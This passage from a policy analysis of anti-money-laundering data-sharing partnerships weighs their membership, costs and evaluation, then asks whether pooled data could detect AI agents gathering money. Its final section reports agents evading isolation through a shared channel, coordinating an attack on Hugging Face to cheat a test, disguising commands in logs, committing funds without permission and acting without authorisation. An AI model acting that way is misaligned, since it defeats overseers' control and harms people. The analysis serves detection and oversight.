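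None of these studies tests whether bank partnerships push money towards payment apps or money transmitters. They make it plausible, and the same criminals would have reason to switch if banks became much better at finding them. But some of the money might not be moved at all if the remaining routes were too slow or expensive.

### Should more firms join?

The main argument for widening membership is that criminals can choose which firms to use. If a scheme used 60 accounts, 40 at banks and 20 at payment apps, a partnership of banks would miss a third of them even if it worked perfectly. That share could grow as criminals move to firms outside the partnership. Payment firms also hold information that banks lack, such as the identities of the individual customers behind a pooled account.

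Cost is a serious objection. *The Weight of Compliance* (2026) cites a 2018 survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions in which compliance cost small banks 0.83% of their assets on average and large banks 0.08%. The survey is old, covers banks instead of payment firms, and comes from a company that sells compliance products. But the tenfold difference makes sense, since a small firm spreads the cost of software and trained staff over far fewer customers. In 2026 FinCEN launched a voluntary survey of what the rules cost MSBs, according to PRIA, a service that summarises federal rules.

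Adding members also adds places where information could leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such leak that year is then about 8% with eight members and about 87% with 200.

If a firm with corrupt owners or staff joined a partnership, it could deliberately warn suspects about what other members had found. The U.S. Treasury describes owners of money services businesses who knowingly laundered drug money, and a compliance officer at a broker who told customers that the broker's surveillance had flagged their trades.

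Finally, wider membership would subject more innocent people to monitoring. Marketplaces and payroll platforms have records of what people buy and where they work, which reveal more than a bank balance. FinCEN's analysis included over 20,000 reports on people described as Chinese students, many of whom may have been living on money from their families. The University of Maryland's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes how overcautious banks already treat ordinary customers as suspicious. People who lose their accounts might turn to informal services, which would make their payments harder to monitor.

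These objections are much stronger for small shops than for large payment companies. It would be sensible to bring in the largest transmitters and fintechs, require partner banks to get customer-level data, and send everyone else alerts that describe criminal methods but don't include names. That would leave thousands of small firms outside the partnerships, some of them complicit. FinCEN can use the reports it already receives to examine these firms, as it did in 2025 when it reviewed over a million cash reports and 87,000 SARs to target more than 100 MSBs near the Mexican border.

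No membership scheme can reach unregistered operators. The Treasury describes a man who ran a money transfer business from his home and moved millions of dollars through American bank accounts to countries including China, Indonesia and India. The banks that held those accounts could still have shared information about them with each other.

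## Measuring whether the partnerships work

Whether more firms should join the partnerships depends partly on how much the current members achieve. Partnerships publish many figures about their work, but they rarely include an estimate of what investigators would have found without the partnership.

### Activity, output and effect

Activity is the work a partnership does, such as sending requests and issuing alerts. Output is the immediate result, such as accounts found, arrests and money frozen. Effect is the crime prevented, which matters most and is by far the hardest to measure.

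These measures diverged widely in Britain in 2024/25. Firms filed 0.6% fewer SARs than the year before, but the money that authorities denied to criminals rose by 59% to £382.6 million, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). Meanwhile, fraud in England and Wales rose by an estimated 31% to 4.16 million offences, according to official crime survey figures cited in the UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report*.

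The association concludes that the quality of reports matters more than their quantity. Better reports may well explain the extra money, but so could a few large cases or more investigators. The increase in fraud doesn't prove that reporting failed either, because fraud might have risen even faster without it.

### The missing comparison

A partnership's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose investigators freeze £10 million with a partnership's help. If they would have frozen £7 million through ordinary court orders, the partnership added £3 million. Nobody can observe the £7 million, so evaluators have to estimate it from similar cases or banks without a partnership.

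FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) presents Austria as a success story. Austria set up a working group on shell companies in early 2026. Its financial police issued 117 freezing orders in 2025 and another 181 by June 2026, so the monthly rate roughly tripled. But the police might have issued more orders anyway once shell companies became a priority. FATF also says the results almost doubled, although its printed confiscation totals fall from €186 million to €18.2 million. A misplaced decimal point seems likely, because the monthly rate would have nearly doubled if the first figure were €18.6 million.

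Some individual cases let us compare what a partnership found with what one bank could have reported alone. In South Africa, a bank noticed what looked like a pyramid scheme among its customers. Alone, it could have reported only its own share, but by working with the authorities and other banks, it learned that three banks held accounts linked to the scheme. The authorities then obtained a court order freezing 60 accounts worth about $458,000, close to the 60 accounts and $480,000 in the running example.

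Such cases are good evidence that partnerships can find dispersed money. But partnerships choose which cases to publish, so the cases don't show how often partnerships find such money.

FATF acknowledges that measuring partnerships' results "remains a challenge". In the same week of July 2026, the Egmont Group (2026) cited the partnerships' "proven effectiveness", a much stronger claim than the published evidence supports.

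### What £250 million over ten years can show

The National Crime Agency says intelligence from JMLIT, the UK taskforce, led directly to the seizure and restraint of over £250 million in its first ten years. This is a measure of output, averaging about £25 million a year, and it shows the taskforce helped in cases involving substantial sums.

The £250 million total does not show how much the taskforce added. The taskforce added £50 million if investigators would have frozen 80% of the money anyway, but £200 million if they would have frozen only 20%. Elsewhere, the National Crime Agency gives almost the same total but counts indirect results as well as direct ones.

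A few cases can also account for much of the total. U4's *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing*, a 2025 review by an anti-corruption research centre, describes a 2022 fraud investigation in which the taskforce found 45 unknown accounts and investigators froze £53 million, over a fifth of the ten-year figure. Restraint is also temporary, and a court may later release the money.

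It can be unclear which programme a reported sum belongs to. *The Economic Crime Levy Report 2024–25*, a summary by the law firm Gherson, credits the Data Fusion pilot with £66 million in restrained assets. The National Economic Crime Centre reported the same amount for the whole taskforce that year, so adding the two figures would probably count the same money twice.

The agency's best measure may be the 10,700 accounts previously unknown to police, because it roughly compares the results with what police already knew. But police might have found some of those accounts later by other means. The totals also leave out costs and any harm banks did to innocent customers when they closed over 8,100 accounts.

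### Comparing one partnership with another

U4 gathered the results that several partnerships report. They count such different things that ranking them would be meaningless.

| Partnership | Period | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce (JMLIT) | 2015 to 2024 | over 10,700 accounts found; over £248 million frozen |
| Hong Kong taskforce | 2023 | 6,400 suspicious accounts found; about $51 million frozen or confiscated |
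| Australia's Fintel Alliance | 2019 | 320 investigations completed; 108 arrests |
| Dutch Serious Crime Taskforce | 2023 | 600 suspicious transaction reports, covering about €77 million |

Hong Kong's figures come to about $8,000 per account, the same as in the running example. In 2022 its taskforce ran a project on money mules who opened accounts at several banks, and found 400 accounts that police had not known about. This suggests partnerships can find small, scattered accounts when they have leads from fraud.

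The Future of Financial Intelligence Sharing programme, run by RUSI and the consultancy NJM Advisory, has done the broadest comparative work, examining 23 partnerships in 2020. Most held regular meetings, and four put public and private analysts in the same office, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). These findings describe how partnerships operate but don't measure how much crime each arrangement uncovers.

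Europol's partnership asked seven others how often their activities helped investigations. Respondents thought several activities regularly did, but Europol's partnership acknowledges that these answers are subjective. In the Netherlands, an evaluation by the consultancy KPMG found that co-location made communication between banks and the FIU more direct, which again concerns activity rather than effect.

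U4 found no comprehensive, independent evaluation of any partnership. It also noted that most sources did not explain how they attributed results to the sharing.

### Starting a case and supporting one

The United States publishes figures on how investigators use the reports that banks file under the Bank Secrecy Act, including SARs and currency transaction reports. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 11.7% of the criminal investigations the tax agency opened in fiscal 2025 began from such a report, but 88.6% of them had at least one report associated with the main subject.

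Out of 1,000 investigations, 117 began from a filing, about 104 of them from a suspicious activity report (SAR). At least 769 others began some other way but had a filing on the main subject.

A report starts a case when it first draws investigators' attention to a suspect. It supports a case when investigators already have a suspect, perhaps from an informant, and use it to find another account or confirm an address. Reports that start cases matter more for detecting unknown networks, while those that support cases help investigators trace a network from one known member.

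Even "supporting" may be too strong a word for the 88.6%, because about two-thirds of the investigations had a currency transaction report on a main subject, and a restaurant that deposits its cash takings can generate these reports without doing anything wrong. A fair test would compare these suspects with similar taxpayers who were not under investigation. The agency also reports a 98% conviction rate for cases with filings, but gives no rate for cases without them.

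In a statement from the IRS (2026), the head of the agency's criminal investigators called this data "often the first signal that something isn't right". One case in nine only weakly supports "often", though a report might have come first in other cases too, for instance if another agency noticed it and passed on a tip.

Other agencies' figures vary widely. FinCEN links SARs or currency transaction reports to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. None of these figures separates reports that drew on section 314(b) sharing from those a bank wrote alone, so they measure the reporting system as a whole.

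### The statistics that agencies did not supply

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has been asking for better figures for years. Its 2019 report, *Bank Secrecy Act*, found that FinCEN and law enforcement agencies gave banks some metrics and feedback on how useful their reports were, but not regularly or broadly. Congress then required the Justice Department to produce annual statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions.

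The department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the new statistics. GAO explains why:

- An investigator may read more than 100 reports for one case, and case files do not record which of them helped.
- The law does not define what it means to "use" a report.
- Prosecutors commonly leave SARs out of court filings because the reports are confidential.

Justice officials thought tracking every report would cost too much. But the department also missed some figures that the tax agency and the Secret Service already kept. Neither agency answered the department's emailed requests. At the tax agency, the person responsible for replying had left.

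By 2024 there were still no comprehensive government-wide figures on the outcomes of these investigations, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). The IRS says it has since launched a program to tell banks which information helps its investigators most. This could improve the banks' reports, but it won't show how many crimes those reports help to solve.

### Cato's criticism and FinCEN's reply from its users

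Anthony (2026) argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that the whole reporting system does not work. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, he compares an estimated 275 investigations with 28.7 million reports and an estimated $59 billion a year in compliance costs.

Comparing 275 cases with 28.7 million filings is unfair. The 275 includes only the tax agency's SAR-initiated cases, while three-quarters of the filings are currency transaction reports, which do not require any suspicion. Anthony also wrongly describes 11.7% as the share of cases that began from SARs, when it covers all types of filing. Applying it to his assumed total of 2,631 investigations gives about 308 cases that began from any filing. If only SARs are counted, there is about one tax investigation per 17,500 reports. That is still low, but it leaves out cases that other agencies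 started.

His better argument is that if reports mostly help after investigators have noticed a suspect, investigators could get the same records with a warrant, which would protect many innocent people's privacy. But a warrant works only if investigators know which bank to ask, and they often don't when the money is spread across 20 banks.

FinCEN's evidence that the reports are useful comes largely from a survey of about 1,400 people who search them. FinCEN says 91% found the data valuable and 86% said it had helped them open a new investigation or examination. The 86% and the 11.7% can both be true, although Anthony thinks they conflict. Most users may have opened at least one case from a report while opening many more from other sources.

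The survey's respondents may not represent all users. FinCEN warns that response rates were below 80% and that it did not analyse how non-respondents might differ. This warning understates the problem, because GAO put the response rates for 2018 to 2022 at between 2% and 10%. If 10% of users reply and 91% of those find the data valuable, the true share among all users could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. GAO (2024) received replies from 60% of the 327 agencies it surveyed about currency transaction reports, so a much higher response rate is possible.

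### Building in a comparison

A partnership could produce better evidence by admitting banks in random order. Suppose ten of 20 banks join this year and the rest wait. Confirmed mule accounts rise from 200 to 290 at the new members and from 210 to 250 at the waiting banks. The estimated gain from joining is 90 − 40, or 50 accounts. Subtracting the waiting banks' increase removes the effect of anything that hit all 20 banks equally, such as a wave of fraud.

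Singapore could try this as it adds banks to COSMIC. The results might understate the benefit, because mules could move to the waiting banks and raise the number found there. Sharing among ten banks would also cover only 45 of the 190 possible pairs among 20 banks, so it would reveal fewer of the links between them.

A supervisor could also plant test cases in a live system, as BIS planted crimes in its simulations. It might open 40 accounts and move small sums of its own money through them in a laundering pattern. If the partnership flagged 12 of them, its recall would be about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The supervisor would have to keep analysts from knowing which accounts were tests, and it would need a way to stop a test from turning into a police investigation. The result would also depend on how well the supervisor imitated real criminals.

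Reviewing a random sample of unflagged accounts can help estimate how many illicit accounts a detector misses. Suppose the software leaves a million accounts unflagged, and reviewers examine 2,000 of them at random and find that two are illicit. That suggests about 1,000 missed accounts, but with only two cases the true number could plausibly be from 120 to 3,600. A larger sample would narrow the range but intrude on more innocent people. Reviewers might also fail to recognise a well-disguised money mule.

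A simpler trial would take 1,000 weak alerts and give reviewers other banks' information on a random half. If reviewers confirmed 60 of those 500 alerts and 35 of the other 500, sharing would have added about 25 cases. This trial would require no data on customers without alerts, but it could not test discovery-driven sharing, because every case would begin with a customer whom one bank had already flagged.

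### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose one detector finds 200 illicit accounts, another finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The estimate is

N = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

The first detector found 30 of the 150 accounts that the second found, or 20%. If the detectors work independently, the first should also have found about 20% of all illicit accounts. It found 200, so the total would be about 1,000. Together the detectors found 320 different accounts, which would leave about 680 undiscovered.

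The method assumes that being on one list does not make an account more likely to be on the other. Shared leads break this assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 illicit accounts, and police give both detectors the same 50. The first detector still finds 200 in total and the second 150, so they independently find 150 and 100 of the other 950. About 16 of those would overlap by chance, bringing the total overlap to 66. The estimate then falls to (200 × 150) / 66, or about 455. The first detector would appear to have found 44% of all illicit accounts when it had found only 20%.

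Partnerships share leads by design, so an estimate that ignores the sharing would overstate how well their detectors work. Analysts could remove the 50 shared accounts before calculating and add them back afterwards, which would bring the estimate close to 1,000 again. They would need a record of where each lead came from.

Both lists must also contain only confirmed cases. If each detector wrongly flags different innocent people, the lists grow without overlapping more, and the estimate is too high.

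Conspicuous accounts cause the opposite error, because both detectors tend to find the same easy cases. A third detector with different data would help analysts measure this tendency. But if another 500 accounts were so well disguised that no detector could find them, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 1,000.

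## Could pooled data reveal money gathered by AI agents?

The partnerships' results so far all concern money that people control. AI agents could also spread money across many accounts. A criminal might direct them, or they might gather money that nobody told them to gather, for instance to pay for computing power. For pooled data to reveal the money in either case, five premises have to hold:

1. The agents keep the money in accounts at regulated firms.
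2. Those accounts share a link that someone could observe.
3. The pooled data contain that link.
4. A model can recognise the pattern without past cases to learn from.
5. Someone can act before the money is gone.

The argument fails if any of these five claims is false. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five are true. The third claim looks weakest, because the clearest evidence that agents are working together is probably in the records of AI developers and cloud providers, which no financial pool collects.

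Nobody can test the argument on a real case yet. The 2026 press reports and incident investigations discussed below describe no case of AI agents accumulating money across many institutions. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since such a scheme would be hard to notice.

### What agents have done with money

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI models could copy themselves onto other computers. A model would need money and computing power to do this, so the tests include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded over 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled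 to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

The 60% is an average over varied tasks, so it does not measure the chance of passing an identity check. AISI simplified the tests and thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. But these results are over a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

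AISI also studied over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents take actions such as trades and transfers, rather than only read data. AISI did not check whether the tools worked as their publishers claimed.

Major US banks have since detected unapproved AI agents working inside customers' accounts, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop*. The customer had usually given the agent a password. Unnamed sources told her that some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions, although Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Mills later said the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

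An agent can also commit a customer's money without permission. Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru*, a Romanian news report, retells a New York Times story about an American businessman who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs. This case, in which one agent committed one person's money, is very different from many agents gathering money.

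### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The best evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate comes from an incident that was not financial. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they did it. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.)

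OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, many of which passed tasks on to more agents. Some agents risked failing their own task to obtain information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. If agents cooperated like this to gather money, they could probably divide up the work of accumulating it across many institutions.

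But the conditions were unusual. All the agents belonged to one company and shared its infrastructure, and those that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an accidentally impossible task. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board, and those that did sometimes got in each other's way. They also tried to create accounts at Hugging Face, which is probably easier than opening accounts at 20 banks, but OpenAI told METR it had seen no attempt succeed.

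### Would agents use regulated accounts?

Agents buying things in the ordinary economy would have trouble avoiding regulated firms, because most sellers take cards or bank transfers. An agent that works through a customer's login does not need to pass an identity check, because the customer has already passed one.

If agents opened new accounts instead, their failed applications could reveal them. If they passed each identity check 60% of the time, they would need about 100 applications to get 60 accounts, and the other 40 would leave records at the institutions that rejected them. Lenders that pool application data could check those records for reused details, as they do to find synthetic identities.

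Crypto is the main reason to doubt the first premise. Anyone can set up a self-held wallet without an identity check, and AISI found that autonomous systems were already transferring cryptocurrency. The public ledger would show the payments but not that an AI agent had made them. A regulated exchange might see the money only when someone converted it into dollars, and an agent that could pay its suppliers in crypto might never convert it. The premise therefore probably holds, at some stage, for only some of the money.

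### What could link the accounts

As with money mules, payments would link the agents' accounts only if the money converged. If it all went to one collector, the collector's bank could see the pattern in its own records. If it converged in stages, finding the pattern would require records from several banks.

Agents may have less need than people to bring money together, because 60 agents could each spend their own $8,000 on computing power and share it. If they all bought from one cloud provider, their payments would go to the same company, but so would those of its honest customers. The provider might notice that 60 customers' machines were working on the same task, but the customers' banks could not.

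The agents might share other traits, such as software, credentials or timing. Shared software is weak evidence because many honest people use the same products. *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Jones Walker, cites a report that Americans downloaded Meta's agent Muse 2.5 million times in under two weeks in September 2026. Suppose all 60 agents use a product that 2% of honest customers also use, and the pool covers two million accounts. A search for that product would return the 60 agents' accounts and about 40,000 honest ones, so only about 0.15% of the results would be the agents' accounts.

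Shared credentials are much stronger evidence. If two accounts at different banks respond to the same secret access key, the same person or software probably controls both. The link could still be innocent, for example if an accountant manages several clients' money or many customers have authorised the same budgeting service.

Timing might help link accounts run by AI agents, because agents on the same computers may start and stop together. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents in the Hugging Face incident stopped at the same time, and METR does not know why. If agents like those had been running 60 bank accounts, all 60 might have become inactive at once. But an outage at an AI service would have the same effect on the accounts of every honest customer who used it, and paydays already cause millions of unrelated payments to arrive together.

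These links are more useful in combination. If only one in 1,000 of the honest customers with the same software also had the same unusual timing, a search for both would return 60 illicit accounts and about 40 honest ones, raising precision from 0.15% to 60%. But an analyst would have to know which timing to look for and have the software and timing data in the same place.

### Which pools record these links

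Financial pools hold only some of these data. The table compares them with an AI developer's own logs.

| Source | Payment times | Devices and logins | Whether an agent made the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment operator, as modelled in Project Hertha | Yes | No | No |
| Data Fusion in the UK | For customers with several warning signs | Unclear | Unclear |
| US sharing under section 314(b) | Once a member suspects money laundering | Once a member suspects money laundering | Banks may share this if they know it |
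| COSMIC in Singapore | For customers with enough red flags | Unclear | Unclear |
| An AI developer's logs | If the agent handled the payment | Often | Yes |

The payment operator has the widest view but holds only one of the three kinds of data. American banks may share all three, but no bank will have grounds to do so if all 60 accounts look ordinary.

Banks often lack the last piece of information themselves. At a conference in June 2026, two industry leaders said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart or know whether a customer had authorised one.

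Six banks from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand want a rule requiring disclosure whenever an AI agent takes part in a transaction, Știrile ProTV reports. If payment messages carried that information, a payment system's operator could search for it across every bank in the system. Agents with something to hide might not comply, but the rule could still help. Once honest agents disclosed their involvement, there would be fewer innocent explanations for an account that seemed to be run by software without any disclosure.

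Approved connections could also create a record of which accounts an agent uses. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains that Citigroup lets approved intermediaries retrieve customers' data, while the broker Charles Schwab is developing a connection that would let agents check balances but not move money. An intermediary that connected one agent to accounts at 20 banks would know that those accounts were linked, even if none of the banks did.

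An agent that logs in with a customer's password would bypass such a connection unless the bank recognised and blocked it. Schwab's chief executive said the company stops "tens and twenties" of these attempts a week, IBTimes UK reports. That is very few compared with 2.5 million downloads of a single product. Perhaps few Schwab customers have tried to use an agent, or perhaps Schwab misses most attempts.

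Banks could fill these gaps by pooling device and software data on all their customers. But this would reveal which devices people own and which services they use, as well as whom they pay, so it would be even harder to justify than the Dutch pool of business payments.

### Recognising a pattern with no past cases

There are no confirmed cases of AI agents accumulating money across many institutions with which to train detection software. At the detection rates for new types of scheme in BIS's Project Hertha, a payment operator would flag about 19 of the 60 accounts if its models were trained on other laundering schemes, and three if they were trained without any past cases.

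The higher figure is more relevant if agents move money much as people do. Sixty agents paying one collector form the same fan-in pattern as 60 money mules, so a model trained on mules should have a fair chance of detecting it, even without data on whether a person or a program made the payments.

But Hertha simulated human customers, and agents may change what normal behaviour looks like. An abrupt change in behaviour was one of its warning signs. A customer who lets an agent pay bills and move savings could show such a change overnight, with no crime involved. If millions of people did so within a few months, a model trained on earlier data might flag many of them. BIS warns that models trained on past cases get worse over time, and mass adoption of agents could speed this up.

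Researchers could test this by adding honest and criminal agents to a simulation like Hertha's and measuring how many of each the models flagged. They would have to guess how criminal agents behave, so a good result would be encouraging but not conclusive.

### Acting before the money moves

In the running example, the operator collects money for eight weeks, so a weekly search would have several chances to catch the scheme before it is complete. Banks can also block access quickly, without proving a crime. Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and others are already restricting outside agents, and most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves.

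Agents could work much faster than the example assumes. The Hugging Face agents attacked the company's servers about three days after the first message on their main board. Official requests for information can take weeks to answer, which would be far too slow. Automatic holds on payments could be fast enough, but they would also delay innocent customers' payments whenever the software made a mistake.

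Banks may also be unsure what to report. If agents opened accounts in false names or stole the money, a bank could report a suspected crime. But if they earned it through legitimate work and kept it in the accounts of customers who had authorised them, there might be no crime to suspect. American banks could not then share information under the section 314(b) safe harbour. Each bank could close accounts that broke its rules, but it would have to find them on its own.

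Banks may be less willing to spend money looking for agents that misuse funds if customers bear the losses. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* examines who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into making a payment, and argues that regulation has not caught up. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* claims that American banks would not have to compensate a customer who had given an agent access, but IBTimes UK says liability would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contract.

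### When a developer reports its own agents

A lead from an AI developer or cloud provider could make the second, third and fourth premises unnecessary. If the developer's logs contain the account numbers, institutions only have to look up those accounts, rather than find a link in pooled data or recognise an unfamiliar pattern.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that records of an agent's tool use and written reasoning can help investigators find the cause of an incident. METR, for example, had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages they sent each other. If 60 agents had been gathering money, similar records might have shown their accounts, what the money was for and which agent was in charge.

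Those running the agents may also be the first to notice trouble. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test on 28 July 2026. AISI then found that some of the agents it was testing had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Suppose a developer's logs contain 54 of the 60 account numbers. Institutions could search for them and find accounts that had taken in a total of $432,000, compared with about $150,000 for a model that found 19 accounts. The search would also raise few false alarms. Investigators could then look for the other six accounts by checking who had transacted with the 54.

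The legal route depends on the country. In Britain, a developer could give the information to the National Crime Agency, which can already receive it from anyone and has technology companies on its taskforce. In the United States, an agency could make a section 314(a) request if it had credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism. An AI agent has no date of birth or social security number, so the request would have to identify the people or companies named on the accounts. A developer could also warn a bank directly, but it could not join the section 314(b) scheme because a developer is not a financial institution.

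An American bank could discuss the transactions with the developer, though not any SAR about them. But Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers And Other Third Parties* (2026) points out that the regulators' 2026 statement confirming this does not address money services businesses or casinos. Customers' privacy rights may also limit what a bank can tell a developer, so it may be safest for the developer to supply account numbers and for the authorities to collect the banks' answers.

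Logs can also be misleading. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR saw only small tests of this technique, but it could not rule out having missed more. To read the records, METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days and relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Searching for account numbers should be easier than reconstructing an attack, but a developer might still need days to produce a complete list.

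A developer investigating a known incident reads the records of the agents involved. Routinely searching every customer's records for signs of hidden money would intrude more on customers' privacy, because this would also be discovery-driven monitoring, and the conversations searched may be more revealing than bank statements.

Investigators are least likely to find leads when agents run on an openly released model on their operator's own computers, because there may be no developer or cloud provider with logs to search. AISI notes that openly released models are harder to monitor than those a company controls. Without logs, investigators would have to rely on a victim, an informant or the payments themselves.
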